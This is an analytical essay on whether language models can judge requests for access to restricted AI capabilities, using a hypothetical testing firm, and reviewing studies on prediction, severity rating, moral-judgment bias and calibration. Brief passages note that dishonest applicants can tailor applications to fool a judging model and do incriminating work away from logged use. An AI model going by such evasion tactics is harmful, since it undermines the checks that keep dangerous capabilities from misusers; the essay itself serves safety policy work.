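Tournament forecasters usually have plenty of independent information. For a question about a large company's sales, a bot can read past results, news reports and analysts' estimates. For Larch, it has a website, some certificates and a report with the important details removed, and Larch chose to supply nearly all of this material. A more skilled forecaster would make better use of the file but would still lack the facts it leaves out.

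Forecasters also start from a base rate, which here is how often testing firms misuse models. A developer can hardly know that rate, and any error in it directly affects the risk score.

Tournament questions also get answers, often within weeks, so the people who build bots can see which changes improve them. The question of what Larch would do with the model might never get a reliable answer, and certainly won't if the developer refuses Larch access.

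Applicants can also adapt to the judge. A dishonest applicant can write its application to get a low risk score and rewrite it after a refusal, whereas a carmaker doesn't arrange its deliveries to fool a forecasting bot.

Finally, many public events combine the actions of thousands of people, whose individual quirks partly cancel out, whereas misuse at Larch might depend on whether one employee gets into debt.

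The lessons that carry over from forecasting tournaments are mostly about method: searching widely, starting from a base rate and changing the estimate by a sensible amount when new evidence appears. These methods will help most with organizations that have long public records. Assessing a listed defence contractor with decades of court cases and news coverage is fairly close to answering a tournament question, while assessing a three-year-old firm in Tbilisi is closer to predicting what a stranger will do.

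### How well anyone predicts individuals

Researchers have tried to predict how people's lives will turn out with far more information than an application file contains. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results appeared in 2020, hundreds of researchers used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. None of their models was very accurate, and the best did only modestly better than a simple formula with four variables.

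*Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, in case the original six had been an unlucky choice. The models had more than 15,000 variables to choose from. Accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than giving everyone the average. The median R² was 0.03. Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, the complex models typically predicted little better than a formula with a single variable. Combined measures, such as a scale of material hardship, were somewhat easier to predict than single answers, probably because some of the chance variation cancels out. Misuse by an approved applicant is more like a single answer, so predictions of it probably wouldn't benefit from this.

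These results come from children's lives over six years and from standard machine-learning methods, so they don't show that conduct is unpredictable in principle. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) makes this point about the original challenge, arguing that larger datasets and more informative variables might improve accuracy. But it says accuracy will probably remain low on the data institutions typically have.

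Teams in a Dutch competition used much better data to try to predict who would have a child within three years (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026, *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*). Using official records on millions of residents, the best model had an F1 score of 0.59 out of 1, and a fine-tuned language model scored 0.57. With a much smaller survey, the best model scored 0.76 but still missed about a third of the people who had a child. Sivak and colleagues estimate that the chance involved in conception and pregnancy alone would limit even an ideal model using the survey data to a score between about 0.86 and 0.94.

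The survey's great advantage was that it included people's answers about whether they intended to have children. A formula using only these answers scored 0.64, higher than the best model built on the official records. So stated intentions can be very informative when people have no reason to lie. Applicants for access also state their intentions, but the dishonest ones have a strong reason to lie.

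Courts and prisons have used risk scores for years to predict reoffending, an outcome closer to misuse. The best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts an investigation by the news organization ProPublica, which found that only one in five people whom the tool expected to commit another violent crime did so. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of prisons in Catalonia, notes that there are often many equally accurate models that disagree about the same person, so even an accurate tool's answer about that person may be arbitrary. Two judging models with the same ranking accuracy could likewise refuse different firms.

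Few studies have tested language models directly on this task, and most used old models. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026), GPT-4o mini compared pairs of defendants and chose the one it judged more likely to reoffend. Its choices added nothing useful to the data already on record. It relied heavily on past arrests and convictions, which often predict reoffending but didn't in this sample. A stronger model might not have done much better, because none of the recorded facts predicted reoffending well. A model judging access requests could make the same mistake by relying on a rule such as "new firms are riskier", which sounds reasonable but may be wrong for the firms that apply.

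Better evidence about conduct can improve these predictions considerably. In *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which residents of low-security treatment facilities in the American Midwest would return to prison within three years. Given one resident who returned and one who didn't, a model limited to information from before their arrival rated the one who returned as the higher risk only slightly more than half the time. During their stays, the residents had also written each other more than 200,000 short notes praising or correcting one another's behaviour. Using BERT, an early language model, to turn those notes into data raised the figure to between 70 and 72 per cent.

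The nearest equivalent in an access programme would be the record of what Larch's testers ask the governed model to do after approval. The comparison is loose because 22 to 25 per cent of the residents returned to prison, whereas misuse of access is presumably much rarer. An attacker who knows the developer keeps logs may also do the incriminating work elsewhere. Still, the result suggests a developer could learn more from a few months of supervised use on a lower tier than from a longer application form.

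### Vouching instead of predicting

Feldman and colleagues propose that developers of biological AI tools leave most judgements of intent to the applicant's institution. A scientist would apply through a university, company or other research institution, which would confirm the scientist's identity, vouch for the planned use and accept responsibility for its own vetting. The developer would decide which institutions to trust and would refuse anyone who is on a government exclusion list, such as a sanctions list, or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

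This approach has several advantages. An employer may have watched a scientist work for years, which would give it the kind of evidence that helped in the study of treatment facilities and that an application file lacks. It also has a reason to be careful, because a developer could cut off the whole institution if it repeatedly vouched for people who misused access. The prospect of losing a job and an employer's trust might also reduce the danger, which a risk score only estimates. Exclusion lists are easier to apply consistently than an opinion about someone's character, and a person refused because of a list can at least find out which list it was.

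American laboratories already use a similar system for dangerous pathogens. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, the government decides which pathogens to control and runs security checks on individuals, while each institution controls access among its own staff. Feldman and colleagues argue that AI developers could adopt their version without waiting for a new law. In biology, their version is probably a better basis for access than a language model's guess about intent. Most biological designs need laboratory work before they have any effect, so most people with a legitimate use already belong to an institution or work with one.

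Vouching still requires prediction, because the institution has to judge its own people and the developer has to judge the institution. Exclusion lists mostly cover people and organizations that have already come to a government's attention. Feldman and colleagues accept that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, that insiders remain a problem and that none of this works for models anyone can download. They also want people to review unusual activity after access begins, partly because vouching can't catch everything.

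The proposal's main drawback is its burden on people without a suitable institution. A start-up without its own oversight bodies would need an established institution to sponsor it, or would have to pay an outside organization to vet it. Independent researchers would need a sponsor too. But a sponsor shares the blame if something goes wrong and may gain nothing if the work goes well, so many would sensibly refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat such a refusal as a further sign of risk, so an honest researcher with few connections could lose access and also look more suspicious for having asked.

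Another proposal is for developers to share lists of users banned for misuse, so that someone banned by one company can't simply move to another. To limit unfair entries, the lists would record only clearly defined violations. Even so, one company's mistake could shut an independent researcher out of several models, with no employer to help contest it.

Vouching would be harder to apply in cybersecurity, where independent people do much more of the legitimate work. A rule that required an institution to vouch for each applicant would shut out individuals such as the blogger Sebastian van de Meer unless they found a sponsor. Larch is a registered company, but it has no university affiliation and no equivalent of a biosafety committee. The bank could confirm that Larch did good work last spring, but would have little reason to take responsibility for what Larch does next year. A larger testing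 firm would understand the work better, but it would be vouching for a competitor.

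## Rating how ethically serious a use would be

A severity rating ignores probability, so an unlikely use can be rated more serious than a likely one. Larch will almost certainly write exploits for clients who have asked for them, which harms nobody. Helping someone shut down a hospital's computers could kill people, but Larch almost certainly won't do it.

Two misuses between those extremes show why a judging model should report severity and probability separately. The numbers are invented, and a severity of 1 is again the harm of wrongly refusing an honest firm.

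| Possible misuse by Larch | Probability within a year | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester probes a server that the contract doesn't cover | 10% | 2 | 0.2 |
| An employee sells a working exploit to an extortion gang | 0.1% | 200 | 0.2 |

If the judging model's output included only the last column, the developer couldn't tell these two problems apart. The developer could reduce the probing by asking Larch for a written list of targets before each job, but that wouldn't stop an employee from selling an exploit. New evidence also affects the columns differently. A good reference from the bank should lower both probabilities, but it doesn't make an extortion gang any less dangerous.

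People also rate harm less consistently when they have to merge several things into one number. In *SciHazard*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had three doctoral candidates rate answers to 173 dangerous scientific questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was 0.57 for overall harmfulness, but 0.81 for how workable the instructions were and 0.77 for how much they added to public knowledge. Neither part is a probability of misuse, so this doesn't directly test the split in the table. But Li and colleagues' explanation, that each rater weighs the parts differently, would apply to severity and probability too.

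### Applying a written rule

Sometimes a judging model only has to match a use to a category that people have already defined. For example, Anthropic prohibits extortion in every tier, so a model applying its rules doesn't need to work out whether extortion is wrong.

Herdel and colleagues tested this kind of rating on the 138 uses of facial recognition that GPT-4 had listed for them. GPT-4 classified each use under the EU AI Act as prohibited, high risk, or limited or low risk. Its answers matched the majority view of three compliance experts 94.5 per cent of the time.

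That figure is probably too high, because the experts saw GPT-4's label and reasons before giving their own answers. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that the experts may have defaulted to the label. Even after seeing the same label, the experts agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a similar scale. Two experts thought the Act prohibited police from using AI to identify suspects in video footage, while the third suggested limited or low risk. GPT-4 had labelled this use high risk because the footage was recorded and the ban covers identification in real time, so its label may fit the rule better than the experts' answers do.

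Export control is closer to access requests, because it also concerns who may receive technology with both civilian and military uses. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Export Control Screening*, Alotaibi, Lisitsa and colleagues gave descriptions of 50 British research projects to two models. A compliance officer at the University of Liverpool had already decided which projects the controls covered.

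| Instructions | GPT-4o accuracy | Llama 3.3 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A plain question about whether controls apply | 73.5% | 70.2% |
| The same question, with the UK list of controlled items | 73.0% | 71.6% |
| Step-by-step questions based on the university's procedure | 86.0% | 83.7% |

Giving the models the list hardly helped. They did better with a series of yes-or-no questions, starting with whether the project would send anything abroad. The published percentages fit a total of 43 projects, presumably because the team set aside seven that the officer found ambiguous. Based on that total, GPT-4o with these questions found 14 of the 16 controlled projects and wrongly flagged four others. The improvement over the plain question was about five projects. The team also revised its instructions after studying the models' mistakes, apparently on the same projects, so the models might do worse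 on new ones.

When the team asked the models to look for errors in their reasoning, GPT-4o corrected 4 of 11 mistakes and Llama corrected none. This method would be less useful for judging real applications, because the team sent back only the wrong answers, and a developer wouldn't know which those were. The developer also couldn't rely on the model's confidence to identify uncertain cases, because GPT-4o's average confidence stayed above 80 per cent on the ambiguous projects.

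A developer could write similar questions for Larch, such as who owns the systems it will attack, whether the owner has agreed in writing, and whether any of the systems control critical infrastructure. The models in both studies are now old, and current ones may need less guidance, but a human could still check each answer separately.

### Judging without a rule

Suppose Larch's unnamed public agency is a police force that wants to break into suspects' phones with a court's permission. The developer's rules might not mention this. How serious the use would be depends on one's view of surveillance and trust in the courts involved, and there is no correct rating to check a model's rating against.

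Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, studied a much more ordinary access decision, whether to let a phone app use the camera, contacts or location. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people in the UK and the US on 111 requests from 14 popular apps, and gave the same requests to six models. For 99 of the requests, they defined no correct answer and only compared the models' decisions with the participants'.

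Across all the requests, the models made the same choice as the majority 75 to 86 per cent of the time. Their agreement with individuals varied far more. A model from the French company Mistral agreed with one participant on 27 per cent of decisions and with another on 91 per cent. Giving a model each person's description of their preferences raised average agreement by less than four percentage points, and lowered it for some people.

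The other 12 requests had fairly clear answers. Six were essential to what the user was trying to do, and every model allowed all of them. The other six were plainly unnecessary, yet most participants refused only four. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six, GPT-4o and Mistral's model refused five, and Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted a request because the reason sounded plausible. For example, they accepted that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. A judging model might similarly accept that a testing firm needs every kind of exploit because it tests security.

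Participants also read GPT-4o's reasons for some of its decisions. Where they had disagreed with it about whether to allow a request, they then accepted its decision 49 per cent of the time. Groschupp and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive. An employee reviewing a judging model's reasons for a severity rating would have the same difficulty.

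When the team accepted GPT-4o's decision to allow a request only if the model was completely confident, it never made the dangerous mistake of allowing something the participant had refused. But this caution left more than a third of requests undecided, and in 30 per cent of the decisions the model did make, it refused something the participant had allowed.

For access to AI, the study's most useful result is that some models can recognize a request that goes beyond its stated purpose, although this rests on only six examples. The agreement figures are less relevant. It makes sense to aim for agreement with a phone's owner, who is entitled to decide how much privacy to give up, but if Larch misuses a model, most of the victims will have had no say in Larch's application. Groschupp and colleagues also assumed that apps wouldn't try to trick the model, which a developer can't assume about applicants.

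### When the wording changes the answer

A severity rating is not much use if it depends on how the developer phrases the question. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on moral dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). They also tended to answer "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice. Llama 3.1 had both biases when trained as a chatbot but not without that training, so the training probably caused them.

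If the developer asks whether to grant Larch access, inaction means refusing, but if it asks whether to revoke access that Larch already has, inaction means letting Larch keep it. A model biased towards inaction might therefore be too strict with new applicants and too lenient with existing users, even when the evidence is the same.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured models' preference for inaction with 218 pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend will do it only if you say so, and in the second, the friend will do it unless you intervene. A model that declines to act in both versions is favouring inaction rather than a particular outcome for the deer. The eight models did this in 6 to 55 per cent of pairs, and larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0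 Flash had the lowest rate, but it chose to act in both versions of 23 per cent of pairs, which is just as inconsistent about the outcome.

These rates are probably higher than a developer would see on typical applications, because the team chose scenarios on which moral theories conflict. The average rate was about 30 per cent on those scenarios and about 17 per cent on a random sample of the larger set they came from.

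Newer models have similar problems. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, running 1.35 million trials to separate the effects of the answer word, the order of the options and their labels. With reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 70 percentage points less likely to choose the same course of action when choosing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, looked nearly unbiased when Huang asked questions and their opposites, but it leaned strongly towards endorsing whatever the question proposed when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were also highly sensitive to small changes in the labels, such as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)"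 and "(B)".

Reasoning reduced some of these effects but didn't remove them all. They were largest when a model's judgment was almost evenly balanced and mostly disappeared when it strongly favored one answer. So the wording probably wouldn't affect a model's judgment of selling exploits to an extortion gang, but it could easily determine its judgment of breaking into phones for the police.

Huang got more consistent results by asking for ratings on a scale, or by letting the model state its decision in its own words and having another model record it. A developer should therefore avoid asking only "Is this use acceptable?" These experiments used moral dilemmas rather than applications, so the size and direction of the biases could differ for Larch. The developer can easily check by giving the model the same file with several versions of the question.

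Ratings on a scale can be too high even when they put uses in roughly the right order. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities of language models, compares a model's harm scores with those of three experts. The model ranked items in roughly the same order as the experts, with a correlation of 0.63, but its scores were about 18 points higher on what appears to be a 100-point scale. A developer that refused every use such a model scored above 60 could refuse some that the experts would score in the 40s. The developer could reduce this problem by giving the model examples that people have already rated and asking where a new use falls among them.

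Different models can also give very different moral judgements. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* describes asking two OpenAI models 1,000 times whether to divert a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o said yes in 41.5 per cent of its answers and o1-mini in 99.2 per cent. A developer that replaced its judging model with a newer one might therefore change its ethical standards without meaning to.

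### Human reviewers disagree too

Severity ratings are harder to test because experts disagree on the right ones. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 people with experience of reviewing biological research that others could misuse to assess up to four real student projects each. One project had modified a fungus to evade cockroaches' immune defences. The work could control pests but might also help someone make other pathogens more dangerous.

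Between 8 and 11 experts assessed each project. For some projects, their ratings covered four of the five possible levels. They also disagreed substantially about what the teams should do, with options ranging from extra training to stopping the project. When asked what share of current synthetic biology research could be misused in this way, they gave answers from 3 to 100 per cent.

US policy didn't require a formal review of any of these projects, because none involved a listed pathogen, toxin or type of experiment. The experts were therefore disagreeing about cases that the rules didn't settle. They also worked alone, whereas institutions usually review such projects in groups. Discussion might reduce disagreement within a group, but two groups could still reach different conclusions.

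| What people rated | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk of biology projects (Greene and colleagues) | 8 to 11 experts per project | Up to 4 of 5 levels used for one project |
| Legal risk category of AI uses (Herdel and colleagues) | 3 experts per use | 0.49 |
| Overall harmfulness of answers (Li and colleagues) | 3 doctoral candidates | 0.57 |
| Harm in model outputs (*FUSE*) | 3 experts | 0.82 |

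The materials and methods differ, so small gaps between these figures mean little. But the figures show why a model's agreement with a single reviewer is weak evidence. Agreement with a panel can also be weak evidence, because if the panel's ratings cover four of five levels, almost any answer falls within their range. A better test is whether the model differs from individual reviewers more than they differ from one another. The reviewers should rate the cases before they see the model's answers, which the experts who checked GPT-4's categories did not do.

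A developer can avoid some of this disagreement by settling it in advance. Severity depends less on who is applying than the risk score does, because an exploit in an extortion gang's hands does the same damage whoever sold it. A panel could therefore agree on severity ratings for the main misuses of each access tier before anyone applies. The judging model would then match each application to the panel's list, which is closer to the export-control task. It would pass anything that didn't fit to a human, which might include Larch's possible police work.

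### Using many narrow raters

Another approach is to give each kind of harm its own rater. *GUARD-D-LLM* (Narayanan and Vishwakarma, 2024) does this for planned uses of language models. A user describes the use they plan and fills in a table of further details. Thirty agents, each responsible for one broad risk such as toxic content or loss of privacy, then assess the planned use. Another agent searches the web for known problems with the tools involved. The system rates the severity and likelihood of the risks, drops those it considers low or negligible, ranks the rest and suggests safeguards.

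For Larch, a developer could use separate raters for damage to critical services, theft of personal data and illegal surveillance. A rater that checks for only one of these harms is less likely to miss it, and a reviewer can see which harm produced a high rating.

But Narayanan and Vishwakarma report no test of the system's accuracy. They don't compare its severity ratings with experts' ratings, or thirty agents with a single well-instructed model. They warn that the system may misjudge specialized uses and malicious intentions, and that it can't tell whether a safeguard would work. The system also assesses planned products rather than applicants, so even if it did well in a test, it would still need to be tested on access requests.

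Adding raters can also produce more false alarms. If each of thirty agents wrongly reported a serious danger in 2 per cent of harmless applications, and their mistakes were independent, about 45 per cent of harmless applications would trigger at least one alarm. Agents running on the same model would probably make many of the same mistakes, so fewer harmless applications would trigger an alarm. But they would also miss the same dangers, so thirty low ratings from one model would be much less reassuring than thirty from independent reviewers.

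## Whether the stated probabilities can be trusted

A developer that acts on a risk score of 2 per cent for Larch assumes that the scores are calibrated. But the score might indicate only that Larch looks riskier than most applicants, and even that comparison might be unreliable.

### Calibration and ranking accuracy

Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, define calibration as a condition that must hold for every score r the model gives:

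P(misuse | risk score = r) = r

Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. The usual measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen misuser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate applicant, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Two other measures look at the numbers themselves. The Brier score is the average squared error, where pᵢ is an applicant's risk score and yᵢ is 1 if the applicant misuses access and 0 otherwise:

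Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups applicants with similar scores into bins. It then averages the gap between what the model predicted and what happened, weighting each bin b by its number of applicants, n_b:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) × |average score in b − share of misusers in b|

A lower score is better on both measures. The table applies them to two imaginary judges that assess the same 1,000 applicants, 10 of whom would misuse access.

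| Judge | Scores it gives | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% to everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.010 |
| B | 60% to the misusers, 30% to everyone else | 1 | 0.301 | 0.091 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a developer identify misusers. Judge B is badly calibrated, but a developer that refused everyone Judge B rated above 45 per cent would stop all ten misusers and refuse nobody else. Judge A's Brier score is still nine times better, because 990 of the 1,000 applicants are honest and the errors in judging them dominate the average. When misuse is rare, a developer should therefore assess ranking accuracy and calibration separately.

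### Rare misuse and the refusal threshold

Suppose 10,000 applicants include 10 future misusers, and a judging model flags 90 per cent of the misusers and 10 per cent of everyone else. It catches 9 misusers and wrongly flags 999 others, so the share of flags that are right is

9 ÷ (9 + 999) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

The flag is still informative, since an applicant's risk rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.9 per cent with a flag and falls to about 0.01 per cent without one. Whether the developer should refuse all 1,008 flagged applicants depends on how bad it is to wrongly refuse access compared with wrongly granting it.

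The earlier comparison of expected harms for Larch also gives a general threshold. Let p be the probability of misuse, A the harm of a false approval and D the harm of a false denial. Refusal is better when

p × A > (1 − p) × D, which is the same as p > D ÷ (A + D).

If a false approval is 10 times as harmful as a false denial, the developer should refuse a request when the probability that approving it would be a mistake is above about 9 per cent. The threshold falls to about 1 per cent if a false approval is 100 times as harmful, and to about 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times as harmful.

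If the ratio is 1,000, refusing all 1,008 flagged applicants prevents 9,000 units of harm and causes 999, so the developer should refuse them even though more than 99 per cent of the flags are wrong. If the ratio is 100, refusing them prevents only 900 units and still causes 999, so the developer should approve them.

With a threshold this low, the difference between an estimate of 0.05 per cent and one of 0.5 per cent matters a great deal, unlike the difference between 40 and 50 per cent, yet it has little effect on the usual measures. A judge that gave 0.5 per cent to applicants whose real risk was 0.05 per cent would have an ECE of 0.0045, which would be an excellent result in almost any published test, but the developer would wrongly refuse nearly all of these applicants. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) describes a similar problem in epidemic forecasting. More capable models scored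 better when researchers assessed their forecasts at one conventional cut-off, but worse when the scoring also covered unusually large outbreaks.

Very low probabilities also take many cases to confirm. If the true rate of misuse among approved applicants were 0.1 per cent, the chance of seeing no misuse in n approvals would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about n = 3,000. A developer would therefore have to follow up about 3,000 approvals without an incident to say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 0.1 per cent. One incident would raise the number to about 4,700. If the developer detects only one misuser in three, it needs about 9,000 approvals without a detected incident. These figures are for all approved applicants together, so showing the same thing for small testing firms like Larch would require following up about 3,000 approvals of such firms alone.

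### Asking the model for a number

No published test seems to have measured calibration on access requests. The evidence comes from predictions of other things, such as hospital deaths and incomes, and from quizzes in which a model says how sure it is of its own answer. The quizzes are less relevant because a better model would know more of the answers, whereas nobody can know for certain what Larch will do.

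The easiest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 15 models and 200 multiple-choice questions. Someone who guessed at random and always claimed to be 25 per cent sure would get a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better), and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models weren't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had by far the worst score.

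On a harder task, even strong models often gave probabilities that were too low. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 the results of published experiments and asked how likely a related biological hypothesis was to be true. The models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.75. But half the hypotheses were true, and the models underestimated the probabilities so often that their Brier scores weren't significantly better than the score from always answering 50 per cent. Telling the models to start from 50 per cent improved their calibration a little but made their ranking worse.

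Models also misjudged the base rate in *AI4Fire* (2026), a test of wildfire prediction. Their stated probabilities were less well calibrated than a forecast based only on the calendar month. Fires made up 34 per cent of the sample, but two models predicted a fire in only 4 and 6 per cent of cases. When the prompt included the true rate, they predicted one in 25 and 17 per cent. A developer has little idea what share of applicants would misuse access, so it can't give its judging model the true rate.

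Some models are much better calibrated than others. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), two frontier models read the same police reports of car crashes and gave probabilities for details that were mostly rare. One was very well calibrated. The other overstated how common the details were, and its calibration error was roughly ten times as large. A developer therefore has to test the particular model it plans to use, and test again when it replaces that model.

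Good data on comparable cases helps too. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), models estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at cybersecurity tasks after seeing the results of other agents, and their calibration error was only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. Nobody has similar data on how firms like Larch behaved after getting access. Even an error of 1.6 points, which is very good for most purposes, is 16 times as large as a threshold of 0.1 per cent.

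Models also tend to use only a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78 to 92 per cent of its ratings. Answers that GPT-5.2 rated at 95 were correct 85 per cent of the time. A scale from 0 to 20 gave somewhat more informative ratings, but its smallest step is 5 per cent, and even a scale of whole percentages has nothing between 0 and 1. A developer with a threshold of 0.1 per cent could ask for odds such as "1 in 2,000". The developer would then need to check whether the model uses the full range or only a few round numbers.

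### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a question offers the answers "A: will misuse access" and "B: will not", the developer can read the probability the model assigns to A. Companies that sell access to their models often don't reveal these probabilities, so the method works best with models that a developer runs itself.

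In 2024, Cruz and colleagues tested the calibration of 17 language models by having them predict from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. Most ranked people well, with AUROCs above 0.8, but their expected calibration errors ranged from 0.14 to 0.63. An ordinary statistical model trained on the same kind of data had an expected calibration error close to zero.

Much of the miscalibration came from instruction training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Before this training, the models' scores clustered around 50 per cent. Afterwards, many were close to 0 or 100 per cent, even when the census data left the answer very uncertain. Asking for a number usually worked better for instruction-trained models. For GPT-4o mini, it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.24 to 0.05 and reduced ranking accuracy only slightly.

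Later tests found the same damage to calibration on quizzes. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven models before and after instruction training. Accuracy changed by less than four percentage points in each, but ECE rose from 0.02–0.07 to 0.33–0.66. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that even very small raw models were well calibrated, but that later training or step-by-step reasoning could spoil this. A developer can't easily avoid the problem by using a raw model as the judge, because raw models are poor at following a long written policy.

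The hospital test by Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, is closer to access requests because the outcome was rare. They adapted a small open model to estimate from patients' records how likely they were to die in hospital. Its AUROC was 0.926, at least as good as that of a conventional model trained on local records. But its average predicted risk of death was 31.2 per cent, while only 2.6 per cent of patients died. If a model judging access requests also overstated the risk of misuse twelvefold, a developer that refused anyone rated at 0.1 per cent or higher would refuse applicants whose real risk was 1 in 12,000.

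Trying the model on a similar question might not reveal such an error. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested models on 316 prediction tasks across 31 datasets. The models' scores for a task were often consistently too high or too low. For GPT-4o mini, the choice of dataset explained only 19 per cent of the variation in ranking accuracy, and the rest came from differences between questions about the same data. A judging model that correctly predicts which firms will renew their access might still be poor at predicting which will misuse it.

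A developer can't look up whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better in general, because the answer can depend on the prompt. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the two methods on identical answers and changed only the text before the answer when reading the token probabilities. This change reversed which method had the lower expected calibration error (ECE) in 8 of 20 comparisons. The developer should therefore test the exact prompt it will use.

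An average can also hide errors about particular groups. One of the models Cruz and colleagues tested gave Black Americans scores 17 percentage points lower on average than Asian Americans with the same true chance of a high income. Most of the other models showed no gap that large. Similarly, a judging model could be calibrated across all applicants and still overstate the risk of every small firm in Georgia.

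### Asking the same question many times

A developer can also run the judging model on Larch's file fifty times and count the verdicts. Agreement among the answers shows that the model is consistent, which is weak evidence that it is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three older OpenAI models. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a graduate-level science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but were no more accurate. In a smaller check, Claude and GPT models sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would explain, so agreement between different companies' models isn't fully independent evidence either.

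Repetition is more useful when combined with stated confidence. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, averaged the two signals. With two runs, the average separated right answers from wrong ones better than either signal did with eight. The average improves ranking, but it isn't a probability of misuse. Even if all fifty runs judge Larch harmless, that doesn't show that its risk is below 2 per cent or any other figure.

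### Correcting the scores with past cases

A model that ranks well but gets the scale wrong is fairly easy to repair if the developer knows how enough past cases turned out. The standard repair, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b, to those cases:

log-odds of corrected score = a × log-odds of original score + b

With a = 1 and b = −4.6, for example, the correction divides the odds by 100, so a stated 10 per cent becomes about 0.11 per cent. If a is positive, the correction keeps applicants in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking.

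In the hospital test, adjusting the probabilities using 50 patients with known outcomes cut the expected calibration error for deaths from 0.286 to about 0.03, with a best result of 0.007. A sample of 200 patients would have included four or five deaths, but if 1 applicant in 1,000 misuses access, a sample of 200 applicants would probably contain no misusers. The developer would need to follow about 5,000 applicants to find five.

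Using cases from another field to correct a model's stated probabilities is risky. When Lee and colleagues fitted a correction on one set of medical questions and applied it to three others, calibration improved slightly on one and got worse on two. A correction based on bank fraud cases could easily be wrong for exploit writing.

The developer's own records have a different gap, because they contain no outcomes for the applicants it refused. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, studied the same problem in child welfare, health care and employment. One remedy is to use only past cases that received the decision in question, here the approved applicants. This works if the reviewers approved at least some applicants of every kind and based their decisions only on information in the file.

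Developers often have language models write the code for this sort of analysis, and Zhang and Coston found that the code frequently fails to account for the problem. Without guidance, the newest models handled it correctly in only 2 per cent of health-care cases and 23 per cent of child-welfare cases. With full instructions about the method, models handled it correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time.

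A more ambitious fix is to train the judging model to give better probabilities. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model to minimize its Brier score, and both its calibration and its ranking improved. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that similar training lowered a small model's calibration error on mathematics but didn't improve its ranking. The model almost always stated high confidence, so it rarely produced low values that training could reward. An extra stage of training on a wide range of confidence values helped. A judging model might need the same extra stage for very small probabilities, and it would need to learn from many applicants with known outcomes.

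### Choosing a threshold from known misusers

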